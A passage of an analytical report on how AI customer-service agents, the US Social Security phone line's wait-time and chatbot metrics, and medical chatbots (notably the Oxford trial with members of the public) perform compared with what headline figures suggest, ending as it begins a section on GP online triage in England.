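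The same bias should make the chats that the agent finished alone look better, since these had gone smoothly enough that neither the software nor the worker intervened. Customers still rated them 0.86 points lower than similar chats with a person. These chats are four times as common as emotional handovers and account for about two thirds of the rating loss on AI-eligible chats, so handling angry customers better would not remove most of the loss.

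Wang and colleagues think these customers disliked the way the agent communicated rather than its solutions, since they contacted customer service again no more often than customers who had dealt with a person. If so, they got an equally good solution in about half the time but enjoyed it less, which many people would accept. (The paper puts the time saving at 64.6%, but that is a logarithmic estimate read as a percentage.) Repeat contact can't confirm their explanation, because here too it misses customers who give up.

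Workers who stepped in on their own initiative did better than those who waited for the software to detect an angry customer, which suggests that earlier intervention helps. Some of the difference may come from workers choosing chats they thought they could save. Alibaba could give the supervision to specialists, who might notice trouble sooner. The workers handling AI-ineligible chats would then lose the spillover only if they no longer had the agent's help with the rest of their work. But the specialists would spend their days with frustrated customers. In the article from Tuck School of Business, Lu asks, "Who wants that?" and recommends extra training, incentives and recognition for such workers.

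### Limits of the evidence

Customers rated only 17% of chats, with similar shares in the treated and control groups, so the agent doesn't seem to have changed how many responded. But customers who respond may differ from those who don't. In the matched sample, customers rated 23% of chats in the comparison for emotional handovers and 16% in the comparison for chats that the agent finished alone, so strong feelings probably make a rating more likely.

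Customers contacted the service again within a week after 43% of chats, even though people did nearly all the work. Some presumably came back because a refund or parcel was still on its way, which customer service could not have changed, and others because nobody had helped them. When the agent roughly equals people on this measure, it is therefore matching a service that customers often contact again.

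The trial also lasted only 17 days and used a system from 2024. Models have improved a great deal since then, and if customers mainly disliked the agent's manner, a newer model might have closed much of the gap. Completing the work is still a separate problem. *AI agents can talk, but can they actually do the work?* (Zhang, 2026) describes a test of 107 online commerce tasks, graded on the outcome, such as whether a product listing went live with the right details. The best model completed 61.7% of them, and agents had trouble with after-sales disputes in which the documents contradicted each other. Zhang is president of Alibaba.com, which sells an AI agent for commerce. The tasks cover far more than customer chats, so the score can't be compared with the 35% on Taobao.

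### An AI assistant for human agents

Earlier in 2024, Alibaba had tested a system in which human agents still handled the conversation. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, first released in March 2026) reports on a four-week trial with 5,940 customer-service agents with less than a year in the job. About half, chosen at random, got an AI assistant that suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. These agents could send the suggestion, edit it or ignore it, and they used it in about a fifth of their chats.

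Agents with access to the assistant identified problems 7.9% faster and finished chats 1.1% faster, and their ratings rose by 0.042 points. Repeat contact within three days didn't change, and the estimate rules out a change of more than about half a percentage point. Ni and colleagues point out that Alibaba's rules determine what an agent may offer a customer, and the assistant didn't change those rules. The AI agent on Taobao also followed standard procedures, which may be one reason repeat contact changed so little in both trials.

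Ratings rose slightly when an AI assistant drafted messages for a person to send, and fell when an AI agent talked to customers directly. This suggests that customers value having a person in the conversation, but the trials don't establish it, because the assistant worked only on after-sales problems, while most of the chats that the agent completed alone were about payments.

The assistant's small average gain also seems to combine opposite effects on different workers. Ni and colleagues divided the human agents into fifths by their ratings before the trial. They estimate that access to the assistant raised ratings by 0.81 points in the bottom fifth but lowered them by 0.28 in the top fifth, where repeat contact also rose by 0.9 percentage points. When they used the assistant, the best agents spent more time away from each chat, mostly to start on other customers' problems, and replied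 more slowly in the later stages.

The rating effects may be exaggerated, because agents in the bottom fifth have often had bad luck as well as weak skills, and their ratings tend to recover even without the assistant. Average ratings for bottom-fifth agents with the assistant rose by 0.80 points between the two periods, and the estimate attributes the entire rise to the assistant. Ratings for agents in the top fifth would also tend to fall without it. The rise in repeat contact among top-fifth agents is better evidence of harm, because Ni and colleagues didn't sort agents by that measure, but the rise is small.

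### A newer agent compared with an older bot

In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (November 2026), Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues tested a much newer agent that answers questions about a bank's referral programme, in which customers earn bonuses for inviting friends. For eight days, the company randomly assigned customers to the agent or to its existing rule-based bot, with about 17,500 conversations in each group. Both systems could pass a customer to a human operator.

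The agent raised the share of conversations closed without an operator from 63.3% to 80.8%, and operators spent 30% less time per customer. Stoianov and colleagues also found that repeat contact within 48 hours fell from 34.1% to 28.9%, which makes it unlikely that the agent was just getting rid of people who then had to return. The gap narrowed from 5.2 points to 2.9 over five days, so part of the early advantage came from customers who returned after the first 48 hours.

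The agent also made fewer mistakes. Assessors who didn't know which system they were judging found at least one error in 9.3% of its consultations, compared with 25.9% of the bot's. Most of the improvement came from a sharp fall in actions unrelated to what the customer needed. In later monitoring, assessors found errors in more of the agent's consultations (12.07%), perhaps because the mix of questions had changed.

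The trial is good evidence that the new agent was better than the old bot, but it doesn't show that the agent was as good as a person, because no group was served only by people. Such a group is feasible. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) compares its system both with a rule-based bot and with operators who handled chats from start to finish.

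Customers' ratings did not reflect the improvement that the assessors found. Average satisfaction was 4.38 with the new agent and 4.45 with the old bot, a difference that could be due to chance. A company that relied only on satisfaction scores would have seen no reason to replace the old bot, even though it made errors nearly three times as often as the new agent.

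## The US Social Security phone line and its waiting-time figures

The waiting time that the US Social Security Administration (SSA) publishes for its phone line has fallen much more than callers' actual wait, whereas the bank's satisfaction scores hid an improvement.

The SSA pays retirement, disability and survivors' benefits. Its national 800 number received about 94 million calls in the 2025 fiscal year (October 2024 to September 2025). Callers can use automated services, which now include an AI chatbot, or ask for an employee. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat who had accused the agency of misleading the public about waiting times, asked its internal watchdog, the SSA Office of the Inspector General, to investigate. The office published its audit, *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), that December.

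### How the average speed of answer works

The agency's headline figure is the *average speed of answer*, which it describes as the average time callers actively wait on hold before they speak to an employee. If the expected wait is more than five minutes, the phone system offers to call the person back. The agency records a wait of zero for anyone who accepts the first offer, however long the callback takes. If a caller stays on hold and accepts a later offer, the agency counts only the time on hold.

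Suppose ten people reach an employee. Three of them hold for 20 minutes, and seven accept callbacks that come after an hour. The reported average is 6 minutes, but the ten people waited 48 minutes on average. If one of the three takes a callback instead, the reported average falls to 4 minutes while the actual average rises to 52.

The reported figure also leaves out people who never reached an employee. Some hung up, and others heard a message that all lines were full. Some accepted a callback but missed three return calls, or were still waiting at the end of the day, when the SSA cancels any remaining callbacks. The agency records these cancelled callbacks as "abandoned", even if the caller waited all day.

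About 25 million calls ended without service during the year. The number of people affected is smaller, since repeat calls are counted separately, but the consequences can be serious. AARP's *How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service* describes an 84-year-old woman in Alaska whose payments stopped after she closed a bank account. She couldn't reach a person on the phone, says the callback she requested never came, and got the problem fixed only after a senator's office intervened.

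In September 2025 the agency reported an average of 7 minutes. Callers who held waited 19 minutes, and callbacks took 62. Over the whole year, employees answered 9.3 million calls from people who had held and made 23.8 million callbacks. If September's callers had divided in the same proportions, their average wait would have been about 50 minutes:

(9.3 × 19 + 23.8 × 62) ÷ 33.1 ≈ 50

This is approximate because it combines the whole year's mix of calls with one month's waits. The reported average allows a closer estimate. If people who held waited 19 minutes and the zeros brought the average down to 7, about 37% of September's callers held, and the average wait was about 46 minutes.

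The table shows the results of this second method for five months. The June and July waits come from a letter to Warren from the SSA's commissioner, Bisignano (2025).

| Minutes | Reported average | Wait on hold | Wait for a callback | Estimated average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 13 | 51 | 109 | 95 |
| January 2025 | 30 | 100 | 152 | 137 |
| June 2025 | 13 | 65 | 115 | 105 |
| July 2025 | 8 | 21 | 60 | 46 |
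| September 2025 | 7 | 19 | 62 | 46 |

The auditors seem to have made a similar calculation. The Washington Post obtained a draft of the audit that included a measure called "total wait time", which averaged between 46 minutes and more than two hours in 2025 (Rein and Kornfield, 2026, *Under Trump, government watchdogs losing their independence*). The draft's revision history showed that someone deleted the measure after the agency reviewed the text. Neither the agency nor the inspector general answered the newspaper's questions, so the reason for the deletion is unknown. The published audit still gives the hold and callback waits separately, but its summary gives figures only for the average speed of answer.

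### A falling average and a rising wait

The table in Bisignano's letter also compares the first eleven months of the 2025 fiscal year with the same months a year earlier. The last row below adds an estimate of the average wait.

| | October 2023 to August 2024 | October 2024 to August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported average | 29 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Wait on hold | 41 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Wait for a callback | 71 minutes | 113 minutes |
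| Share of answered calls handled by callback | 31% | 73% |
| Estimated average wait | 50 minutes | 98 minutes |

The reported average wait fell by almost half even though both kinds of wait got longer. The agency used the same rule in both years to count some callers' waits as zero, but those callers grew from under a third to nearly three quarters of the people who reached an employee.

The longer waits don't prove that the agency was performing worse. Calls surged in early 2025 after Congress passed the Social Security Fairness Act, which affected more than 3.2 million beneficiaries. The auditors also didn't check the previous year's figures, which came mostly from an older phone system. But both of the waits behind the reported average were rising, so the fall in that average can't be evidence of faster service.

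The previous administration benefited from the same rule. Government Executive's *In partisan letter, Bisignano shifts blame on 1-800 call times* credits Bisignano's predecessor, Martin O'Malley, with getting the average below 13 minutes by the end of 2024. In October 2024, the agency reported an average of just under 13 minutes, but the estimated average wait was more than an hour and a half.

### The chatbot and the callers it "served"

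In August 2024 the SSA began using a new phone platform with a chatbot that answers 74 frequently asked questions. According to the auditors, automation handled about 300,000 calls a month in the 2024 fiscal year and almost 2.9 million a month in 2025. The agency adds these automated calls to the ones its employees answered, for a total of 68 million callers "served" in 2025, 65% more than the year before.

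Automated calls grew, but much less than these figures suggest. Until April 2025 the agency counted automated responses rather than calls, so a caller who asked about a replacement card and then about an office's location counted twice. The Social Security Administration acknowledges in its *Annual Performance Report FYs 2025–2027* that the total for 2025 includes this double counting. Under the corrected method, automation handled about 2.1 million calls a month between May and August. The starting point is also uncertain, because Bisignano's letter implies about a million automated calls a month in 2024. On those figures, automated calls roughly doubled, while employees answered 15% more calls in the first eleven months of the year than in the same months a year earlier.

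A call counts as "served" by automation if the caller got an automated response and didn't go on to an employee, which makes this part of the measure close to a containment rate. Callers who hung up in the automated system without responding or completing a task count as abandoned. There were 3.8 million of them between May and September, compared with about 10 million calls that automation handled. But a caller who asked a question, got an irrelevant answer and hung up would apparently count as served.

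AARP, an organisation for older Americans, called the line about 25 times to test the bot. It couldn't answer some basic questions about benefits for spouses and survivors, and it sometimes confused retirement benefits with a separate programme for people on low incomes. Kristen Dama, a lawyer at a legal-aid group in Philadelphia, told AARP that the bot had cut off some clients after treating their questions as answered, but that it had improved dramatically since its launch. These accounts are limited evidence about a system that handles millions of calls, many of them simple. Someone who wants a replacement Medicare card, for example, can now request one at midnight without speaking to anyone.

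The agency's own survey can't establish how often the bot helps, because the agency offers it only to callers who spoke to an employee. On average, 87% of those who responded said the SSA had resolved their issue on the first contact. The survey leaves out callers who dealt only with automation, who made up about a third of those the agency served in September 2025. The SSA also reviews transcripts of automated calls and collects comments through its website, but the web form covers every kind of service, and people have to go to the site to fill it in. Adding the survey to automated calls would help, although people who hang up in frustration would still miss it. To hear from them, the agency would have to contact a random sample of callers afterwards.

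### What improved, and why

The auditors concluded that the agency's published phone figures were accurate and that its service had improved. They recalculated the monthly figures from the phone platform's data and got the same results. The figures were accurate in the sense that the agency had correctly applied its own definition, which the audit explains in detail.

Between October 2024 and September 2025, the wait on hold fell from 51 minutes to 19, and the wait for a callback fell from 109 minutes to 62. Callers abandoned 911,000 calls in the queue in September, down from 1.6 million the previous October. Those who gave up in September had held for 22 minutes on average, longer than the people who got through, so the 19-minute figure would probably be higher if it included them.

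An hour's wait for a callback is also less of a burden than an hour on hold, because the caller can cook or work in the meantime. It is still a burden, since the caller has to be free to answer and the agency doesn't estimate when it will call. The SSA could publish both waiting times, so that it wouldn't have to weigh one against the other.

Most of the improvement came in July 2025, when the average hold fell from 65 minutes to 21. The number of employees available for the line had fallen from about 4,700 to just over 4,000 by June, but in July the agency assigned about 1,000 field-office employees a day to answer calls. Daily calls also fell by about an eighth that month. The chatbot had been greeting callers since April, so it is unlikely to explain such a sudden drop in hold times. Jessica LaPointe, president of the union council for field-office staff, told Government Executive that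 any gain was "driven by the infusion of staff, not technology". The auditors credited the technology as well as the staff, because the new platform could take more calls at once and automation left employees with fewer questions to answer.

Field-office employees don't serve visitors or do their other office work on days when they answer the 800 number. SSA managers told the auditors that they had found no major problems at the offices as a result, but the auditors didn't verify this. The phone figures therefore reflect the benefit of moving the staff but not any harm to the offices they left.

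### The dispute over what to publish

The SSA published hold and callback waits for only a few months. In October 2024 its performance website gave only the average speed of answer. The site added hold and callback waits in March 2025 and live waiting times in April. USA TODAY's *How long will you wait for Social Security help?* (2025) reports that the agency took the page down for ten days in June and brought it back without the live waits. By July the only phone figures left were the average speed of answer, the calls handled by automation, the total served and the share of calls answered within certain times.

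Bisignano told Congress that if the agency displayed a wait of an hour and a half, "people are going to be discouraged and not call". That could happen, and some of those people might lose money by putting off a problem, but others would use the information to go online or call at a quieter time. The argument is also weaker for monthly averages, because few callers would look them up and members of Congress need them to judge the service.

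Warren's staff tested the line with 50 calls in June. More than half never reached a person, and the answered calls took an average of 102 minutes. The sample was small, and the agency's own data for June show a shorter hold of 65 minutes, but both figures are far above the reported 13 minutes.

Warren (2025) also noticed that the website showed an average of 19.2 minutes next to a chart in which fewer than 10% of calls were answered within 20 minutes. Both figures can be correct if the average counts callbacks as zero and the chart counts the time they really took, although Warren called the combination impossible. The Social Security Administration's performance report gives similar figures for 2025, with an average of 15 minutes but only 13.9% of calls answered in under 10 minutes. That percentage would have been far higher if it also counted callbacks as zero, so the agency already seems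 to have a measure based on real waits. Its target is to raise the share of calls answered in under 10 minutes to 33% in 2026 and 75% in 2027.

In September, the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) reported that the agency had removed more than 45 measures from its website. Bisignano replied that the page now had 30 kinds of data, up from 11 under the previous administration, which hadn't published hold or callback waits there either. He had also defended the average speed of answer as a long-standing method. Both points are fair, and his letter gave Warren the missing waits. But the share of callbacks has more than doubled, so the two years' figures aren't comparable even though the method is the same.

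The Social Security Administration has also described the figure more broadly than its definition allows. Its press release on the audit, *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* (2025), said that the "average wait time" had fallen from 30 minutes to 7. Warren told Nextgov that Bisignano had lied about waiting times (*SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report*). The audit doesn't support a claim that the data were false, but it shows that most people who reached an employee had waited far longer than 7 minutes.

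### Developments in 2026

The SSA has continued to move staff to the phones. CBPP's *Trump Administration Personnel Policies Harming Social Security Customer Service, Risk Lasting Damage* cites reports that the agency reassigned another 500 field-office employees in December 2025 and 800 people who processed claims and other requests in January 2026. CBPP, a policy institute critical of SSA staff cuts, accepts that the agency has had some success in shortening holds but argues that other work has suffered. A caller may get through sooner but find that a claim is late because the person who would have processed it is answering phones. Bisignano dismissed such criticism, saying "People boo at Yankee Stadium, even when they're winning," in ABC News' *After long waits at the Social Security Administration* (2026).

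Data that the Social Security Administration sent to Congress in June 2026 support part of his case. Between October and April, 75% of callers who wanted an employee reached one, up from 55% two years earlier. This figure is better evidence than the average speed of answer, because counting callbacks as zero waits can't affect it. Employees answered 40% more calls on the 800 number and 20% fewer at field offices, or 12% more in total, while the agency's permanent staff shrank by 15%. Visitors to field offices waited 21 minutes, down from 30.

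The data don't include time spent on hold or waiting for a callback. The Social Security Administration (2026) also announced in June that automation was handling nearly 40% of calls, but it is unclear which calls that total includes. Between October and April, automation handled 13.2 million calls, which is 37% of the calls the agency served but only 27% of those it received. The published share therefore probably leaves out calls that ended without service.

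Bisignano's *Statement for the Record* (2026), his testimony to a House committee, reports an average speed of answer of under 5 minutes in May. It also reports that "self-service or convenient callbacks" resolved nearly 74% of calls. Little can be inferred about automation from that figure, since employees make the callbacks, but it can be used to estimate roughly how long other callers spent on hold. If automation handled 40% of the calls and callbacks 34%, the remaining 26% held the line, and a 5-minute average would mean that they held for about 12 minutes. That would be a further improvement on the 19 minutes of September 2025. The wait for a callback can't be estimated in the same way.

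The Social Security Administration reported an average wait of 5.6 minutes for the 2026 fiscal year, compared with 28 in 2024. It also reported no busy signals for six months and its highest answer rate in more than a decade (*Social Security Administration Reports Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026*, 2026). It could reach its 2027 target of 3 minutes by answering sooner or by persuading more callers to accept a callback.

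## Medical chatbots: written cases and the Oxford trial with members of the public

Klarna and the Social Security Administration counted results after their systems went into use. With medical chatbots, the task often changes earlier, in the tests that developers cite as evidence that a model is good at medicine.

Many of these tests use questions from medical licensing exams. A question gives a patient's age and symptoms, when the symptoms began and any relevant illnesses, and asks for the diagnosis or the next step. The question writer has already gathered these facts, but in a clinic the doctor has to gather them through *history-taking*, which means asking patients about their symptoms, past illnesses and medicines. A patient may say only "my stomach hurts" and not think to mention a new pill.

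Doctors learn a great deal by asking patients questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients. For 66 of them, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the one they finally accepted. The letter must have helped, so the figure doesn't isolate the value of the conversation, but asking questions was clearly a large part of diagnosis.

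Testing a chatbot on complete written cases narrows the task, because the chatbot doesn't have to find out which details matter. When people use the chatbot at home, that work shifts to them, and they have to decide for themselves what to mention.

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) used a language model to turn each case into a single message, which had to contain every clinical fact needed for the right answer. (Triage means deciding how urgent a case is and who should deal with it.) The median message was 564 words long. A good score on such a test doesn't show that the chatbot could have got those facts from someone who typed one line. The test is still useful, because a chatbot that fails with all the facts is unlikely to do better with half of them.

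Many people now rely on chatbots at this stage. ChatGPT gets more than 40 million healthcare questions a day, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a survey in which 41% of those who used AI for health information said a major reason was to decide whether to see a provider.

### How the Oxford trial worked

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Nature Medicine, February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested what happens when members of the public have to describe the case themselves. The lead author, Andrew Bean of Oxford, also led the benchmark review *Measuring what Matters*. The team preregistered the trial by recording their design and analysis plan before they collected the data, which makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards.

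Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and revised them until they agreed on the best course of action in each. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, then listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Each scenario also included irrelevant details about the patient's life, so participants had to work out what mattered.

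The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use any source they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, which produced 600 responses per group.

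Participants answered two questions about each scenario:

- *Course of action*: they chose between self-care, a routine doctor's appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department and an ambulance. An answer was correct if it matched the doctors' choice.
- *Relevant conditions*: they named every condition that had influenced their choice. An answer was correct if at least one condition was on the doctors' list, and wrong guesses cost nothing.

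The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models and asked them the same questions. They added this comparison after preregistering the trial.

### The results

| | Relevant condition | Right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Models in conversation with participants | 68.6%* | not measured |
| Participants using a chatbot | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
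| Control group | just under half† | no significant difference from chatbot users |

*Average of the three models; counts any mention of a relevant condition. †Estimated from the paper's odds ratio.

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people with a chatbot. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right course of action. Across all groups, about 43% of these choices were right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing, and every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

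In a summary on their website, Bean and colleagues conclude that people are "better off using online searches or their own judgment". The trial supports this for naming conditions. But choosing the right course of action probably matters more to a patient's health, and the chatbots had no detectable effect on how well participants did this.

The fall from 94.9% to under 34.5% may also exaggerate how much accuracy was lost when people used the models. An answer needed only one correct condition, so a longer list was more likely to succeed. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, while a language model asked for every relevant condition will often name several. The question about the course of action allowed only one answer, and the models scored only about 13 percentage points higher than their users on it. For Llama 3, that difference could have been due to chance.

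The middle row of the table shows where the fall occurred. About 26 points came between the full scenario and the conversation, largely because the models had less information. At least another 34 came between the conversation and the participant's answer, even though the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition. On these figures, incomplete histories explain less than half of the fall. The two losses aren't fully separate, though, since a chatbot given few details may offer a vague list of possibilities that is harder to choose from.

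The trial had no group that spoke to a doctor or nurse. A web search is a fair comparison for someone deciding at home whether to seek help. But if a health service replaced a phone nurse with a chatbot, the original task would include asking the questions the nurse asked, and doing only as well as a web search would be a poor result.

### What the transcripts showed

The researchers read 30 conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In 7 of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in reply to a question from the model. One participant given the gallstones scenario never told the chatbot where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

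In one example, two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One added that the headache had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o correctly advised that participant to seek emergency care. It advised the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues treat this as a case of inconsistent answers to similar messages, but the sudden onset was also important evidence, since it points to bleeding around the brain.

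StatsChat (2026), a New Zealand blog about statistics in the news, argues that it is fair to blame a chatbot for lacking information the user didn't give it, because doctors, like lawyers and plumbers, learn what to ask people who aren't specialists. The argument is convincing in this example because a stiff neck with a severe headache was already a warning sign, and one question about when the headache began would have supplied the missing fact.

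The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) reports that about half of the mistakes seemed to come from "user error", such as leaving out relevant symptoms. Calling this user error assumes that choosing the relevant symptoms is the user's job. In a clinic, people would be more likely to blame the doctor for not asking. Bean told OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026), "People don't know what they are supposed to be telling the model."

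The models also gave misleading answers when they had useful information. In two conversations, the model first gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones as the participant supplied more detail. In two others, it focused on a single term that wasn't central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". A model gave one participant both an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number.

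Participants often missed correct suggestions among the wrong ones. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions that participants finally named, 38.7% were correct, only slightly more than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random. Some had asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and one person withheld information to test the chatbot. Others used the chatbot well, including one who steered Llama 3 from a misreading of kidney stone symptoms to the right conclusion.

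Thirty conversations are too few to establish how common each problem is, but they show that better questions from the chatbot would solve only some of the problems.

Participants' opinions of the chatbots were a poor measure of how much the chatbots had helped. After the trial, those who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models for medical purposes, although they had been no better at choosing a course of action and worse at identifying the conditions.

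### Exam questions and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues then checked whether tests without human participants could have predicted these results. They gave the models 236 questions about the conditions in the ten scenarios, taken from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for people, but their scores were largely uncorrelated with participants' performance on the matching scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users answered correctly.

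Simulated patients should make a test more realistic, because the chatbot has to hold a conversation. The researchers told GPT-4o to play a patient without medical knowledge, gave it a scenario and let it consult each of the three models. Across 300 conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right action 57.3% of the time. They did much better than the human participants on both measures.

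The simulated patients also varied much less than real people given the same scenario. Each pairing of a model with a scenario was run ten times, and in 26 of the 30 pairings the simulated patients chose the right action either every time or never.

The simulations also did not reliably identify which scenarios people would find difficult. For GPT-4o, when simulated patients scored 30 points higher on one scenario than on another for the course of action, people scored only about 10 points higher. The relationship was even weaker for Command R+, and there was none for naming conditions with any model. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per model, but they do not support replacing human participants with this kind of simulation.

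Better simulated patients may predict results with real people more accurately. The simulated patient in the Oxford trial was a general-purpose assistant told to use lay language. *MTDiag* (2026) instead uses a model trained on what people type to ChatGPT, so that its simulated patients' messages are incomplete and imprecise. It would take a trial like Oxford's to show whether this makes the results match those of real people.

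Simulations can also help find faults, even if they can't predict how often people will encounter them. *SIM-UT* (2026) used simulated users to test three WhatsApp health chatbots, deployed in India, South Africa and Kenya, over two to four rounds. After each round, the developers could change the chatbot's instructions in response to the failures found.

### Objections to the trial

The most obvious objection is that the models are old, since the researchers collected their data between August and October 2024. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Star that the models behind ChatGPT are now much better at health questions and that the company has phased out the one used in the trial. But a co-author of the trial writes in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer versions "suggest the same problems remain".

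Newer models still make serious mistakes. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports on a consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The tool recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions, but it underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, GPT-5.5 did best of three models on questions about breathing problems, but all three sometimes advised less urgent care than the patient needed.

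The tests show that newer models can fail on written questions. But neither had members of the public describe a case in their own words, so the tests can't settle whether newer models help people more than GPT-4o did. The Oxford trial gives reason not to infer how well a model helps people from how well it answers written questions.

A second objection is that the scenarios were invented. Participants weren't ill and could only pass on what they had read, whereas someone with a real pain can press on it, notice that it has moved and answer questions that no scenario writer anticipated. But the scenarios also put the symptoms into clear words, which a frightened or exhausted patient may struggle to do. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

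Participants also earned only £2.25 each, so some may have made little effort. That could explain why scores were low overall. But the control group earned the same, so low effort would explain how the groups compared only if it lowered scores more for people using a chatbot than for people searching the web. This is possible, since a chatbot's questions are easy to ignore.

### Newer chatbots that ask questions first

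Chatbots that interview people before answering have since done better than chatbots that let the user lead the conversation, so interviewing can narrow the part of the gap caused by missing details. There is less evidence on whether people make better decisions as a result, because most of the newer studies measured the chatbot's answers or users' opinions.

By default, recent models ask more questions but often give advice before the patient has answered them. In July 2026, Hua and colleagues ran three models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, on four cases that began with a vague message such as "leg sore maybe pulled it". The first reply asked at least three questions relevant to urgency in 8 of the 12 runs, and gave self-care advice in 9. In the leg case, all three models suggested treatment for a muscle strain before asking about the risk of a blood clot.

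A short instruction to ask questions first reduced the 9 runs to none, but the questions were still incomplete. In one case, a patient who was vomiting turned out to have diabetes and to have skipped insulin. Even with the instruction, only one of the three models asked about chronic illness or medicines in its first reply. Each case ran once per model and condition, with scripted patients, so the results show that models can give premature advice but not how often real users get it.

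The largest test with real symptoms comes from Google. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to five versions of a chatbot. One let the user lead the conversation, while the other four asked follow-up questions to draw out more information. An answer counted as accurate if its five suggested diagnoses included the one the participant reported getting from a healthcare provider. The four versions that asked follow-up questions were on average about 28% more accurate. Versions that chose their own questions did about as well as those that followed the standard questions doctors learn.

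These results cover a small share of the roughly 40,000 people who enrolled. Of those, 13,917 completed a conversation, 1,228 reported a diagnosis, and clinicians assessed 517 of the diagnosed cases. The people in the assessed cases resembled the rest in age, gender and weight, but people who get a diagnosis may have clearer symptoms than those who don't. If longer interviews also put off people with vague complaints, the interviewing versions would look more accurate for that reason alone.

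The chatbot was also more accurate than doctors who read the same conversations. The doctors couldn't ask their own questions, so this comparison doesn't test their history-taking, just as exam questions don't test the chatbot's. Breda and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but think its effect is small, because the chatbot still did better when the conversation contained enough information for a diagnosis.

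Their accuracy measure covers only the list of diagnoses. In the Oxford trial, more than half of the fall in accuracy came after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition, when people had to recognise it and decide what to do. A chatbot could interview well and its users could still fail at either step.

People seem willing to answer the questions. In a blinded comparison in *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025), 130 people discussed their own health concerns with two Google chatbots, in random order. They rated the one designed to ask for more detail as more helpful, more relevant and better tailored to them. The study did not measure accuracy or decisions. The Oxford participants thought well of GPT-4o, which is a reason not to treat ratings as a substitute for those measures.

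Google has also tested history-taking in a clinic. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), its AMIE system interviewed 100 patients in Boston up to five days before their appointments. The final diagnosis was on AMIE's list of possible diagnoses in 90% of cases and among its first three suggestions in 75%. The doctors found the interviews useful preparation, and evaluators who didn't know who wrote each plan rated AMIE's and the doctors' plans similar in overall quality. The doctors' plans were more practical and cost-effective.

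AMIE did much of the work that exam questions leave out, but people still did the triage. Clinic staff ruled out emergencies before patients could take part, and the study excluded mental-health complaints and patients who couldn't use a computer. A doctor watched every conversation and corrected errors afterwards. No doctor had to stop a conversation on the preset safety grounds, but *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (Live Well News, 2026) reports that doctors corrected or added to as many as six conversations. The study had no comparison group, so it shows that this arrangement is workable under supervision, but not that it is better than an ordinary appointment or safe without a doctor watching.

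Some evidence on patients' decisions is more encouraging. Xi (2026), on the website 2 Minute Medicine, summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues of what patients intended to do and what care they got. After using an AI symptom checker, patients were less uncertain and used healthcare more appropriately. These measures are closer to the outcome that matters than a list of diagnoses is, but a change after using a tool is weaker evidence than a difference between randomly assigned groups.

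A Chinese trial has a design closer to Oxford's. According to Syfrah, a site that lists clinical trials, participants first guess the cause of a described illness and choose a level of care, then revise both answers with the help of either the DeepSeek chatbot or a search engine. ClinicalTrials.Veeva lists the trial, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, as completed. Because participants answer before and after using the tool, researchers can measure how often people change a correct decision to a wrong one after using the chatbot, as well as the reverse.

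## Online and AI triage in English general practice

The Oxford participants had to describe an illness to a chatbot in writing. People in England increasingly have to do something similar to get an appointment with their GP (general practitioner), the family doctor who is usually their first contact with the National Health Service.

### From the phone queue to the form

Many GP practices used to give appointments to whoever got through first when the phone lines opened at 8am, and some still do. In *Digital triage in GP*, Watkins describes working as a trainee GP at one such practice. Patients who got through could book quickly, but others phoned for days and found every appointment taken. Some of those who saw a GP could have gone to a pharmacist instead.

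Most practices now also offer "online consultation", which usually means sending in a written request. There are two ways of sorting these requests:

- *Plain form*: a receptionist or clinician reads the request and decides how urgent it is and who should deal with it.
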